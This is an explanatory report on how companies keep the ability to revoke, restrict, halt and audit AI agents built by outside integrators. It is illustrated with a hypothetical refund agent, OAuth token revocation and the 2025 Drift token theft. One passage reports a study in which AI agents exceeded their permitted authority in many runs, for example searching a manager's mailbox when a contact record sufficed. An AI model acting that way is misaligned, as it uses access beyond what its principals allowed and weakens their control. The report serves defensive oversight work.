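# Keeping control of AI agents built by outside integrators, and why responsibility stays with the company

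## Agents built by outsiders and what operational control of them means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as databases, e-mail or payment systems. For example, a program that looks up a late order, decides on a refund and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the order is not. Many companies don't write agents themselves but hire an integrator, an outside firm that designs, builds, connects or runs agents for a company. Integrators include consultancies, traditional systems integrators (firms that make separate computer systems work together) and the deployment teams of AI laboratories.

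An agent built by an outside integrator acts in the company's name and spends its money, but the people who know how it works, and sometimes those who control access to it, work for someone else. During the build, the integrator often makes the technical choices that determine whether the company can still cut the agent off, change what it may do, stop it halfway through a task and find out what it did. These choices matter because the company's responsibility to customers and regulators mostly stays the same however they are made.

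### Who builds agents for companies

At first the AI laboratories mainly sold access to their models, and customers or their consultants did the rest. Some customers struggled. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants as enterprise customers struggle* gives an example from early 2026. The retail chain Fnac tested customer-support agents that ran on OpenAI's and Google's models. They repeatedly confused one serial number with another, and Fnac solved the problem only with help from another AI company, AI21 Labs. OpenAI then had about 60 engineers for hands-on work with clients. By mid-November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 800, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Barron's estimated the number from LinkedIn data and recent acquisitions because neither laboratory publishes a figure. The industry calls them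 forward deployed engineers, meaning a vendor's engineers who work inside the customer's organisation and build systems there.

Both laboratories have set up separate companies for this work. OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company in May as a standalone unit that it majority-owns and controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners, including Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. The new company was to gain about 150 engineers and deployment specialists at the start by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm. It has also agreed to buy Northslope, which takes the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

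Anthropic's counterpart took its present name, Ode with Anthropic, in July 2026. Hellman & Friedman (2026), the private equity firm that founded it with Anthropic and Blackstone, describes it as a standalone company built around the staff of an acquired AI services firm, Fractional AI, alongside engineers from Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, puts the venture at $1.5 billion and describes small teams of senior engineers who use Anthropic's Claude models when they can and rival models otherwise. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) lists community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems among the intended mid-sized clients, and says such companies lack the in-house resources to build and run AI systems. Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and other integrators lead the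 work for the largest enterprises.

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed in the summer with $2.5 billion and $1 billion, though ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech's latest gambit to drive AI adoption* notes that both keep their engineers in internal divisions. Anthropic and the buyout firm Hg are planning another consultancy, which should open by the end of 2026 with hubs in London and Berlin, according to The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy*. The older integrators are also working with the laboratories. Greiner (2026) reports in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* that IBM's consulting arm now works with engineers trained by OpenAI. Accenture, Bain and McKinsey are taking part in an Anthropic academy that aims to train more than 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is investing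 $100 million to train AI engineers*.

So a client of one of these firms is usually hiring someone with a stake in particular models, and that stake can shift to another developer's models. Fractional AI would end an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined Anthropic's venture, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026).

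Sellers and analysts differ on how much the client will be able to do alone after an engagement. Emma Rowand, an analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital, described the AI laboratories' services arms to Barron's as vehicles for a land grab in which "the land is operational dependency". AWS says it designs its engagements to leave customers self-sufficient, and OpenAI promises patterns that the client's team "can own and extend over time". Both companies are describing their own services, and their descriptions are compatible with Rowand's remark, since an integrator can hand over every file and still leave a client that has to call it before each change.

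### Three paths to an agent

*Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, separates three ways a company can come to use agents. On the do-it-yourself path, the company buys AI tools directly, and its own technical, legal and business staff adapt and govern them. This gives the company the most control, but it can build only what its own skills allow. A company can also outsource a whole business function, such as customer support, to a service provider that uses agents in its own operation. The client then buys a result and may know little about which agents produced it.

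The rest of this text mostly concerns a path between those two, in which an integrator designs and builds agents within the company's environment, using the company's existing systems, the integrator's own code and third-party AI tools. In the version that Mayer Brown analyses, the company contracts directly with the AI tool suppliers, the company or its AI supplier hosts the tools, and the integrator has permission to work on them. Many companies like this arrangement because their privacy and security rules favour keeping inputs and outputs inside their own environment.

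Who runs the agents after launch matters at least as much as who wrote the code. Under what Mayer Brown calls primary support, the integrator continues to operate, monitor and adapt the agents. Under secondary support, the company or someone it appoints does that, while the integrator trains its staff and handles the problems they cannot solve. Two clients with the same software can therefore be in very different positions a year later, because one has staff who work on the agent every day and the other has to call the integrator. The outside team may also be very small. 赵 reports in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI usually places one to five engineers with a client for months to years. If one of those engineers leaves, much of the working knowledge may be lost.

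The paths overlap. Engineers who pass the first stage of Anthropic's academy spend 12 weeks leading a real project at their own organisation with Anthropic's support, which is close to building in-house. If an integrator puts one component in its own cloud account for convenience during a pilot and never moves it, the project has shifted some way towards outsourcing without anyone deciding to outsource.

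### A refund agent and its parts

The example throughout this report is a hypothetical retailer whose agent, built by an integrator, handles 2,000 refunds a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. That is about 83 refunds an hour, or one every 43 seconds. The agent can approve refunds of up to €200 each and has access to the customer database and the payment system. If every refund were wrong and at the €200 limit, the retailer would lose about €16,700 an hour, or €400,000 a day. An actual fault would normally cost less, because many refunds are small and many are due anyway. These figures also exclude any harm the agent could do with the customer data.

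Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The orchestration code, an ordinary program that runs the agent's loop, sends the model her message and the instructions, which set out the refund policy and the agent's task. The model proposes looking up the order. The code then calls a tool, here the connection to the customer database, and presents a credential, which is a key, password, certificate or token that lets an agent or a person use a system. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a system accepts as proof of permission. The database checks whether the identity behind the credential has permission to look up the order. A permission is an action or a set of data that a system allows an identity to use. The order details go back to the model, the model proposes a refund of €60, and the code calls the payment tool in the same way. All this runs on a host,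 usually a cloud account. The software records the agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and results in a trace.

Each of these seven parts can sit with a different firm. The table gives common possibilities; individual contracts differ.

| Part | Whole function outsourced | Integrator inside the company's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's account with an AI laboratory | The company's own account, which the integrator's engineers also use |
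| Instructions | The provider, perhaps with one text for several clients | The company's systems, or a store that the integrator keeps |
| Orchestration code | The provider | The company's account, often mixed with components that the integrator reuses elsewhere |
| Tools | The provider, connected to whatever systems the client opens | The company's systems, through connectors that the integrator wrote |
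| Credentials | The provider; the client issues those for its own systems | The company, if it issued them; the integrator may have created them or kept copies |
| Hosting | The provider | The company or its AI supplier; sometimes the integrator |
| Traces | The provider, which sends the client reports | The company's logs, or a monitoring service that the integrator set up |

The right-hand column is less clear-cut than the phrase "inside the company's environment" suggests. Mayer Brown says that agents may send prompts, outputs and usage data to outside models, other third parties or the integrator's own environment, and that integrators generally want to keep and reuse their connectors and prompts. Outside services can also hold a company's credentials. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, describes a 2026 breach at Braintrust, a service that companies such as Notion and Stripe use to measure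 the quality of their AI systems. The breach exposed customers' keys, which were live production credentials. An inventory that covers only the agent itself would miss copies of credentials held by such services.

### Four powers and three tests

Operational control is the company's practical ability to revoke, change, interrupt and verify an agent, within a known time and without the integrator's help. In the refund example the four powers look like this:

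- To revoke is to end the validity of a credential or a grant of access, so that the payment system refuses the agent's next call. De-provisioning goes further and permanently removes the agent's identity with everything it was entitled to.
- To change is to alter the agent's permissions, for instance to lower the ceiling from €200 to €50 or to close off customers' home addresses.
- To interrupt is to halt the agent's work while it is running, so that no further action takes effect. Refunds already waiting in a queue count as further actions.
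- To verify is to establish what the agent did, from its traces and from records that the agent does not write, such as the payment ledger.

None of the four replaces another. If the retailer halts the agent but leaves its credentials valid, an automatic restart can let it start making payments again. If the retailer revokes the credentials but cannot read the traces, it will not know which of yesterday's 2,000 refunds to check.

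Each power has to pass three tests. The first is whether the company's own staff can use it. A particular person must have the login and the authority, know the steps, and be on duty, including on Sunday nights, when the refund agent is working. The second is how fast they can use it. Someone should measure that time and judge it against the agent's pace. If the refund agent takes ten minutes to stop, it issues about 14 more refunds, worth at most €2,800, while if it takes eight hours, it issues 667, worth up to about €133,000.

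Another test is whether the arrangement still works when the integrator is unreachable, which may happen because of an outage, insolvency, a dispute with the client or a break-in at the integrator. An arrangement can pass the other two tests and still fail this one. For example, the retailer's staff may be able to halt the agent themselves within seconds from a control panel, but if the panel runs on the integrator's servers, they can't use it when those servers are down.

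Owning an agent's code is different from having operational control of the agent. A retailer may own all of the refund agent's code and keep a copy, but this does not let it stop the agent if it runs in another firm's cloud account with credentials that firm's engineers created. If the retailer administers the payment system, it can shut the agent out of that system even if it owns none of the code.

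A contractual right depends on somebody else honoring it. Mayer Brown sensibly advises the parties to settle who can suspend an agent or change its authority, but a clause naming the retailer's operations manager does not give her a login. In discussing who should bear the risk of a decision, the same guide refers to the party with the "right and practical ability" to make it. Operational control concerns the practical ability, and the right helps later if the parties argue about who pays.

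Reports are weaker evidence than they appear because the integrator chooses what goes into them. A monthly summary showing that 99% of refunds complied with policy may be accurate and still give the retailer no way to check any of them. Mayer Brown's list of what a company should be able to see is much closer to what the retailer would need for verification: agent logs, decision traces, records of tool use, prompts and system instructions, and the version of the model in use.

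Thoughtworks approvingly quotes Ken Liu's remark, in an interview with ChinaTalk, that companies can rent access to frontier intelligence but cannot rent operational control. Thoughtworks sells advice on such matters, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The remark also goes a little too far, because a company can rent many of the tools of control, including log storage, monitoring and the gateways that check an agent's calls. But it cannot pass the first and third tests by renting, because they depend on what its own people can do when the integrator does not answer.

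### Two hard cases

Suppose first that the refund agent runs in the integrator's cloud account and the contract lets the retailer order a stop at any time. The retailer phones the integrator, and an engineer there shuts the agent down. This arrangement fails two tests, because the retailer's own staff cannot stop the agent themselves and the retailer cannot get it stopped if the integrator is unreachable. How quickly the agent stops depends on who the integrator has on call at the time.

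The retailer may still have more control than this suggests, because it runs the payment system and the customer database. If its staff issued the agent's credentials for those systems, they can cancel them there, and the payment system will refuse later refund requests no matter what the agent does in the other account. They may also be able to lower the agent's refund ceiling there, if the payment system can apply a limit to one identity. Cancelling the credentials also works as an interruption for refunds, provided it stops requests that the payment system has accepted but not yet paid. It does not affect customer records that the agent has already copied or e-mails that it sends through the integrator's mail service. The retailer has the least control over verification, because the ledger shows which refunds went out and when, but the integrator holds the traces that contain the customers'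 messages and the agent's steps.

The retailer therefore has partial control, all of which comes from the systems it kept for itself and none from its right to order a stop. It would lose most of that control if refunds went through the integrator's own account with a payment company, because it would have no credential to revoke at the point where the money leaves.

In the second case, the agent runs in the retailer's own cloud account, and the retailer holds all the credentials and stores the traces. The integrator's engineers have gone, and nobody on the retailer's staff understands what they built. The retailer has permission to change or stop anything, but an administrator who wants to stop the agent has to work out which of several hundred processes it is and whether another program will restart it. If the agent shares a credential with the checkout system, revoking it stops sales as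 well. To lower the €200 ceiling, somebody has to know whether the figure is set in the instructions, the code or the payment system's settings, and an edit in the wrong place may have no effect. The traces are complete, but nobody can tell what a normal one looks like.

This retailer can interrupt its agents crudely, by closing the whole account, but it has little else that would pass the tests at a useful speed. Mayer Brown warns that a company may discover the same problem when a contract ends, finding that it lacks what it needs to operate its agents because the knowledge sits in prompts, configurations, monitoring rules and operating notes. Mid-sized companies seem most likely to end up in this position. Anthropic and its partners set up Ode for such companies, reasoning that they cannot staff this work themselves, and Jennifer Hamel of the research firm IDC says in IT Brew's *Tech giants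 aggressively chase forward deployed engineers* that smaller companies have had a harder time hiring people with AI skills.

Controlling an agent takes less understanding than building one. Someone at the retailer has to know where the agent runs, which credentials it uses and what else uses them, where each limit is set, how to halt it and how to read its records, but nobody there has to explain why the model proposed a particular refund. An operations team can learn this much, and can test its knowledge by switching the agent off on a quiet morning without the integrator's help.

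### When the integrator would respond better

A reasonable objection is that a retailer insisting on handling its own emergencies could easily handle them worse than the integrator would. The integrator built the agent, has probably seen the same fault at other clients, and may have engineers working overnight.

The limited evidence on building agents somewhat favours the objector. The bank BBVA had worked alone for months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then showed the team another way to build it, with some agents checking the output of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to the bank's own account as 赵 relays it. BBVA is a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it is not a neutral source. Microsoft and AWS are investing on the assumption that a client's own staff would be slower and do the job less well, according to Kahawatungu's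 *Microsoft, AWS deploy engineers to client companies to help adopt AI*, but their investment doesn't show that the assumption is correct. Both examples also concern building agents, so they are not evidence of who copes better when an agent is paying out money wrongly.

Still, the objection is probably right for ordinary faults, and the definition of operational control allows for it. The retailer can let the integrator watch the agent and respond first on every normal day, as long as the retailer's own staff can act when that arrangement breaks down. It can break down for reasons unrelated to skill. The integrator may have caused the problem by mistake, or a thief may have used an integrator's password. A fault in a component that the integrator reuses may hit thirty clients in the same hour, and the retailer may be the last to get help. The integrator may also earn more while the agent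 is running, and so be slower to stop it.

The two tasks also require different skills. Finding out why the agent overpays may take the integrator's best engineer two days, while one trained person can cut off its access to the payment system. If she does so mistakenly, human staff will have 83 refunds to process for each hour the agent is cut off, which is a small harm compared with a possible loss of €16,700 an hour.

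That comparison favours the company because refunds can wait, but some work is urgent. Mayer Brown gives the example of security software that detects and responds to attacks on a company's computers, where speed is a core requirement and waiting for human review does more harm than good. If an inexperienced employee halts such an agent during an attack, the company may be worse off than if she had done nothing. The objection is strong in this case. The company still needs a way to stop the agent without the integrator, but it also needs a replacement, such as an older rule-based system or a shift of human analysts, and staff who have practised the switch.

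## Revoking the agent's access and the integrator's

A retailer that stops working with its integrator, or suspects that someone has stolen a key, has two sets of access to cancel. The refund agent has credentials that let it read orders and pay customers. The integrator has its engineers' logins to the retailer's cloud account, the keys its build and monitoring tools use, and the administrator rights it gained during the project.

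Revoking the agent's credentials and closing the accounts of the integrator's engineers are separate steps, and the retailer needs to do both. If it revokes the agent's credentials but an engineer keeps her administrator rights, she can issue new ones, and so can anyone who steals her password. If it closes the engineers' accounts but doesn't revoke the agent's credentials, anyone who kept a copy of them can still access the payment system as the agent.

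The agent's access and the integrator's are easily mixed up. The quickest way to connect an agent during a pilot is for an engineer to log in and let the agent work through her account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that an agent's actions often can't be told apart from those of the user whose access it borrows. It recommends that an agent acting for someone prove what it may do on that person's behalf while remaining identifiable as a separate party, and that an agent acting on its own have its own credentials, permissions and audit trail. The refund agent works through the night with nobody logged in, so it needs its own identity. If it uses the engineer's account instead, refunds will stop when the retailer closes that account on her last day, and a retailer that notices this in advance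 will be tempted to leave the account open.

### How an agent gets its tokens

Much business software uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone within limits and without their password. For the refund agent it works roughly like this:

1. Someone registers the agent as a client with an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The agent receives a client ID and usually a secret.
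2. The owner of the data, here the retailer, approves a grant of access, for instance to look up orders and issue refunds.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token, which typically works for minutes or hours, and often a refresh token, which lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens.
4. The agent presents the access token to the payment system with every request. When the token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token.

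Some agents have no refresh token and use their client secret to request new access tokens. In that case the retailer has to cancel the secret.

South advises companies to leave these decisions to a dedicated authorisation server or identity provider, the central system that holds staff accounts and checks logins, rather than build separate logic into each tool. The retailer's administrators can cut off the refund agent in one place if it is registered with the retailer's identity provider, but not if the integrator registered it with the integrator's. Like many agents, the refund agent may also reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It would then log in to an MCP server, which logs in to the payment system with its own credentials, often through custom code. Revoking the agent's token leaves those credentials in place.

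*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel a token early. The client sends the token to an address at the authorisation server, which checks that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Because of this check, the retailer can't make the request if the integrator registered the refund agent and holds its secret. The retailer must instead withdraw the grant or get an administrator of the authorisation server to invalidate the tokens. It can do either without the integrator only if its own staff have enough authority on that server.

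A success reply doesn't prove that the intended token was revoked. Under the 2013 standard, the server sends the same reply when a token was already invalid, so an administrator who pastes in the wrong string gets a success message while the real token keeps working. AuthHero, an open-source authorisation server, accepts requests to revoke an access token and reports success without looking anything up, because it doesn't store access tokens. Its developers document this behaviour.

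*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a company's identity provider or security software cancel all of a user's tokens with one request, even though neither is the client. That would help a retailer whose integrator registered the agent. But the proposal is an unfinished draft, and its February version expired in August 2026. Here too, the server's reply means only that revocation has begun. Because the request applies to all of a user's tokens, it would also log out an employee if the agent runs under her login.

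### How long a revoked token keeps working

Access tokens come in two main designs. A reference token is a string that means nothing by itself, so the payment system has to check with the authorisation server at each request. Once the server deletes the token's entry, the next request fails. A self-contained token carries the agent's identity, permissions and an expiry time, and the authorisation server signs it so that nobody can alter it. The payment system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server. This is fast, and refunds continue when the authorisation server is down. But the payment system can't detect that someone has revoked the token, so it accepts the token until it expires.

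Suppose the refund agent uses self-contained tokens that last 60 minutes and no system rechecks them. An administrator revokes everything just after the agent has received a new token. The refresh token is dead, so the agent can't get another access token, but the one it holds works for another hour. At one refund every 43 seconds, the agent can approve about 83 more, worth up to €16,600. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the expected figure is about half that. Other arrangements give these worst cases:

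| Arrangement | Longest delay after revocation | Further refunds | Most they could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no recheck | 60 minutes | About 83 | €16,600 |
| 15-minute token, no recheck | 15 minutes | About 21 | €4,200 |
| 5-minute token, no recheck | 5 minutes | About 7 | €1,400 |
| Payment system asks the issuer and reuses the answer for a minute | 1 minute | 1 or 2 | €400 |
| Payment system asks the issuer at every request | None, apart from any delay between servers | None, or very few | Close to €0 |

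All the figures apply only if the administrator also cancels whatever the agent uses to renew its token. If she forgets, the agent gets a new access token when the old one expires, and shortening the token's life doesn't help. The figures also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem.

Renewing a five-minute token 288 times a day instead of 24 adds trivial load, but refunds stop if the authorisation server is down for more than five minutes. If the payment system checks the token with the server at every request, any outage stops refunds at once. A retailer can accept that, since refunds can wait. It would be a bigger problem for the security agents discussed earlier, which have to keep working during an attack. Parecki mentions a compromise in which the issuer publishes a compressed list showing which tokens are still valid, and other systems consult it.

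If an administrator discovers during an incident that the agent's tokens last an hour, she can't shorten the ones already in use. She can still block the agent's identity inside the payment system, if that system allows it, so that it refuses the agent's requests even if the token is still valid. She can do this without the authorisation server or the integrator, and for the refund agent it is the quickest reliable measure.

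### Revocation and de-provisioning

Revoking an agent's access leaves its identity in place, including its client registration, its roles and its accounts in other systems. Anyone with the right permissions can issue it a new credential in seconds. This is convenient after a false alarm but risky once the integrator has left for good, because nobody monitors an unused identity. De-provisioning removes the identity as well as the access.

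South suggests managing this centrally with SCIM, a standard that lets a company's directory create and delete accounts in other software. When the retailer deletes the refund agent from its directory, the connected systems delete the agent's accounts too. This works only for systems connected to the directory. A key that an engineer created by hand in the payment company's dashboard will still work, and so will a copy of that key in the integrator's monitoring service.

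### What can outlive a revoked credential

Cancelling every credential still doesn't guarantee that the agent's work has ended, because some of it may no longer depend on them. In the refund example four kinds of leftovers are likely:

- Derived credentials. The agent may have used its token to obtain another one, or passed part of its access to a second agent that writes to customers.
- Queued jobs. Forty approved refunds may be waiting for a separate program that pays them with its own credential.
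- Scheduled tasks. A program that the integrator set up may retry failed refunds every night at two.
- Operations already accepted elsewhere. The payment company may have taken a refund for settlement tomorrow, and it won't ask for a token again.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show that an agent's work can continue despite the usual signs that it has been cut off. In their example, a remote worker program serves two separate grants of authority, A and B. Work under A has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. An operator then shuts A down. The cancellation request returns success, the operator revokes the original token, and the local process exits. All three observations are correct, yet the queue still holds the message, and the worker can still complete the reserved transaction under authority that no longer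 exists.

Shutting down everything ever connected to A would also be wrong, because the worker has valid tasks under B. For the retailer, A might be the access it gave the integrator, and B the access its own operations team has. A worker that pays refunds for both should lose A and keep B.

Zhu and Wang's remedy first retires grant A, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Every system that can complete an action then puts up a barrier against requests that rely on A. Each system must also account for what it accepted earlier, and messages in transit between systems must match up at both ends, because two systems can both report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. In their notation, if system p accepted action k under the retired grant, k must have a receipt and come before p's barrier b in p's own log (k ≺ b). They compare positions only within one system's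 log, since sequence numbers in different systems have no common order.

When a grant is revoked, a task that relied on it may continue if another grant is enough to justify it. For each task, the method records the smallest sets of grants that would suffice. If grant A is revoked and grant B suffices alone, an operator can move the task to B through an explicit new authorisation, which may not widen what the task does. If the task needs both A and B, it can't move and has to finish, expire or stop. The retailer can review the integrator's scheduled tasks the same way, asking whether the retailer's own authority would be enough to run each one.

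The check has three possible outcomes. "Quiescent" means that the retired grant has no remaining way to cause a new action. "Not quiescent" means that there is proof that something, such as a queued job, is still live. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, perhaps because an outside service does not list its pending operations. A timeout or an agent's own assurance is not enough to change an indeterminate result to quiescent. A quiescent result does not reverse earlier actions, so a refund that the payment system accepted before the barrier stays paid.

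Companies with outside integrators will probably often get an "indeterminate" result. Zhu and Wang argue that if a system the agent can reach provides neither a full list of its operations nor an enforceable barrier, nobody can settle the question from the remaining evidence. An integrator's reusable connector, running in the integrator's own account, could easily be such a system.

Zhu and Wang ran only 17 test cases, on a local program that keeps a ledger, with no real payment, cloud or login service. An action scheduled beforehand still went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where they retired the grant but put up no barrier. It failed in both cases with a retired grant and a barrier, and again after a restart and when an outdated process tried it. All 17 results matched the expected ones, and a separately written checker agreed with them and rejected all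 44 traces that the researchers had altered. Zhu and Wang designed the method, the cases and the checker themselves, and the work is a preprint. The tests support the narrow point that the barrier at the destination is what stops a late action. They don't show how often late actions happen in companies, or whether commercial services could supply the receipts that the method needs.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

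In August 2025 a thief used tokens taken from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy data from hundreds of those companies. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, ran Drift as a ready-made product rather than building it for one client. But as with an integrator's agent, the outside firm's own cloud account held tokens that opened its clients' systems. Many clients had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they store customer records and support requests.

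Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired. Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and copied material from it. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services account and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how that second step was possible.

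In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google's threat intelligence group date the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. They judge that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and report that the attacker searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

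Several parties could cut off access, each for a different part of it:

| Who | What it could cut off | When it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | The OAuth tokens that Drift held for all its customers | 20 August, together with Salesforce |
| Salesforce | Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and the whole connection | Tokens on 20 August, the Drift connection by 27 August, all Salesloft connections by 28 August |
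| Google | Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace accounts | Reported on 28 August |
| Each customer | Drift's account in its own systems, and keys it had created for Drift | Cloudflare completed this from 25 August |

The dates for closing the connections come from Salesforce's *Security Advisories*. Salesforce restored the other Salesloft connections on 7 September but kept Drift disabled, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce.

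The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account from a customer. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, spent several days looking around, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft, and Cloudflare first heard of the breach on 23 August. Cloudflare then took the containment steps that the vendors recommended. From 25 August it also disabled Drift's user account, revoked the client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software.

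Cloudflare could do all of this on its own systems, so it didn't need Salesloft to revoke access. But the stolen token stayed valid for eight days after the attacker's first login, during which Cloudflare didn't know it had anything to revoke. Shorter-lived access tokens might not have helped much, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens. A Salesforce rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's known internet addresses might have helped more, by restricting where the token could be used without revoking it.

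The central revocation on 20 August also had gaps. In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which meant giving it new tokens, and in its next update it reported no sign of continuing malicious activity. But according to Mandiant's final timeline, the intrusion lasted until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, so customers who reconnected promptly were storing new tokens with a vendor that had not yet secured its systems. The initial advice, based on information from Salesloft, was that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators found that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read a very small number of mailboxes on 9 August. The new advice was to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

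Customers had a lot to do themselves. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but if a customer had connected Drift to another program with an API key (a fixed key that the customer creates in that program), only the customer could revoke it. Larsen and colleagues told customers to review every connection in Drift's settings, replace the credentials, search their logs for the attacker's addresses and look for secrets in the stolen data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of stolen support cases and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft could not have cancelled those tokens, because the attacker had used Drift only to read them and they were otherwise unrelated to it.

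Other companies had less to undo. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes how the security company disconnected the vendor from its Salesforce system when it learned of the breach, although the attacker had already reached business contacts and basic case data. The security firm Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and its Secureworks business had shut down its copy of Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. If that removal was complete, the thief had no Secureworks connection left to use. Retiring an unused chat agent gave better protection here than a fast response would have, though few companies think of it as urgent security work.

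### Removing an integrator without breaking the agent

If the integrator's departure is planned, the retailer has time to move the agent onto credentials it controls before cancelling the old ones. The order below suits a departure that takes a few weeks, with both parties still cooperating.

1. List every identity, including the agent's, the engineers' and those of the integrator's build, monitoring and support tools. The integrator's own list is a starting point, but the retailer should compare it with the lists of connected applications, users and keys in its payment system, customer database, cloud account and model account. For each entry, note what uses it and which queued or scheduled jobs depend on it.

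2. Make sure that at least two of the retailer's own staff have full administrator rights in each of those systems and have logged in recently. Check that password recovery doesn't go to an integrator's e-mail address or phone.

3. Take away the integrator's administrator rights, its ability to create credentials and its access to the place where the retailer stores secrets. If its engineers still have to help with the move, leave them accounts that can see the agent's settings and test system but no live keys. This has to come before the retailer issues new credentials, since otherwise the departing engineers can read those too.

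4. Create a new identity for the agent in the retailer's own identity provider, with the same permissions as the old one or fewer. Issue new credentials for the connectors as well, if they log in to the payment system separately.

5. Move the work across, beginning with a small share of refunds while the old identity handles the rest. Go through the scheduled and queued jobs one at a time. Let a job continue if the retailer's own authority is enough for it, with a new authorisation under the new identity, and stop it if nobody at the retailer can say what it is for.

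6. When the agent runs entirely on the new identity, watch the logs for any use of the old one. Each use points to a program that the list missed, or to someone with a copy of the credentials. A week of silence is reassuring but doesn't cover jobs that run only at the end of the month.

7. Revoke the old refresh tokens and client secrets, then the access tokens, and block the old identity in the payment system. Keep the block in place for longer than the longest token lasts. Let the payment company settle refunds that it accepted properly, and check the queue for any others.

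8. Disable the integrator's remaining accounts and replace every secret that its engineers could have read, even if it formally belonged to someone else. This includes the retailer's key for the AI model and any password that an engineer typed during a support call. Closing an account doesn't make its owner forget a key.

9. After a full month-end, de-provision the old identities. Keep the logs and a record of which identity belonged to whom, because a dispute over an old refund may turn on it. If an outside service can't confirm that it has cleared its pending operations, record the result as unknown, name someone to watch the payment ledger and set a date to check again.

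After a break-in at the integrator, the retailer should change the order and first block the old identities in the payment system and the customer database, then remove the integrator's rights. The agent will be down while staff make the list and issue new credentials. Cloudflare did this when it disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and then, from 26 to 29 August, began reconnecting them with new secrets and tighter controls. A similar four-day outage of the refund agent would leave human staff with about 8,000 refunds to process. A retailer that has practised the planned version and has an up-to-date list from it should need much less time.

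## Changing what the agent is allowed to do

A faulty agent can often keep working with less authority. If the refund agent starts approving doubtful claims for damaged goods, the retailer may want it to keep paying small refunds while staff handle larger ones. Cutting its limit from €200 to €50 per refund would reduce its maximum wrongful payout by three quarters, to about €4,200 an hour.

Such cuts follow the principle of least privilege, under which an agent has only the access that its task requires. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five levels at which a company can apply it. For the refund agent they would mean roughly this:

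- Tools: the agent can't see a tool for exporting the customer database.
- Steps: it can't call the payment tool before it has looked up the order.
- Values: it can refund at most €50, and only to the original payment method.
- Data: a lookup returns the order without the customer's home address.
- Delegation: a second agent that writes to customers gets no right to pay them.

Unneeded access is a risk even when nobody attacks the agent. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up e-mail might search a manager's mailbox when the contact record was enough. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks were completed at least once without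 overstepping. Because the researchers built the shortcuts into the tasks, these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on an agent to stay within its authority when it has access to more.

### Three places to set a limit

The retailer can set the €50 limit in the agent's instructions, at an enforcement point in front of its tools, or in the payment system that receives the agent's requests. An enforcement point is where software allows or refuses an action. In front of the tools, it is usually a gateway, a program that the agent's calls pass through.

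| | Instructions | Gateway | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the limit | Whoever can edit the instructions, often the integrator | Whoever administers the gateway | The retailer's payment administrators |
| How quickly | Minutes, unless the text is part of a software release | Minutes | Minutes, if the system supports a limit per identity |
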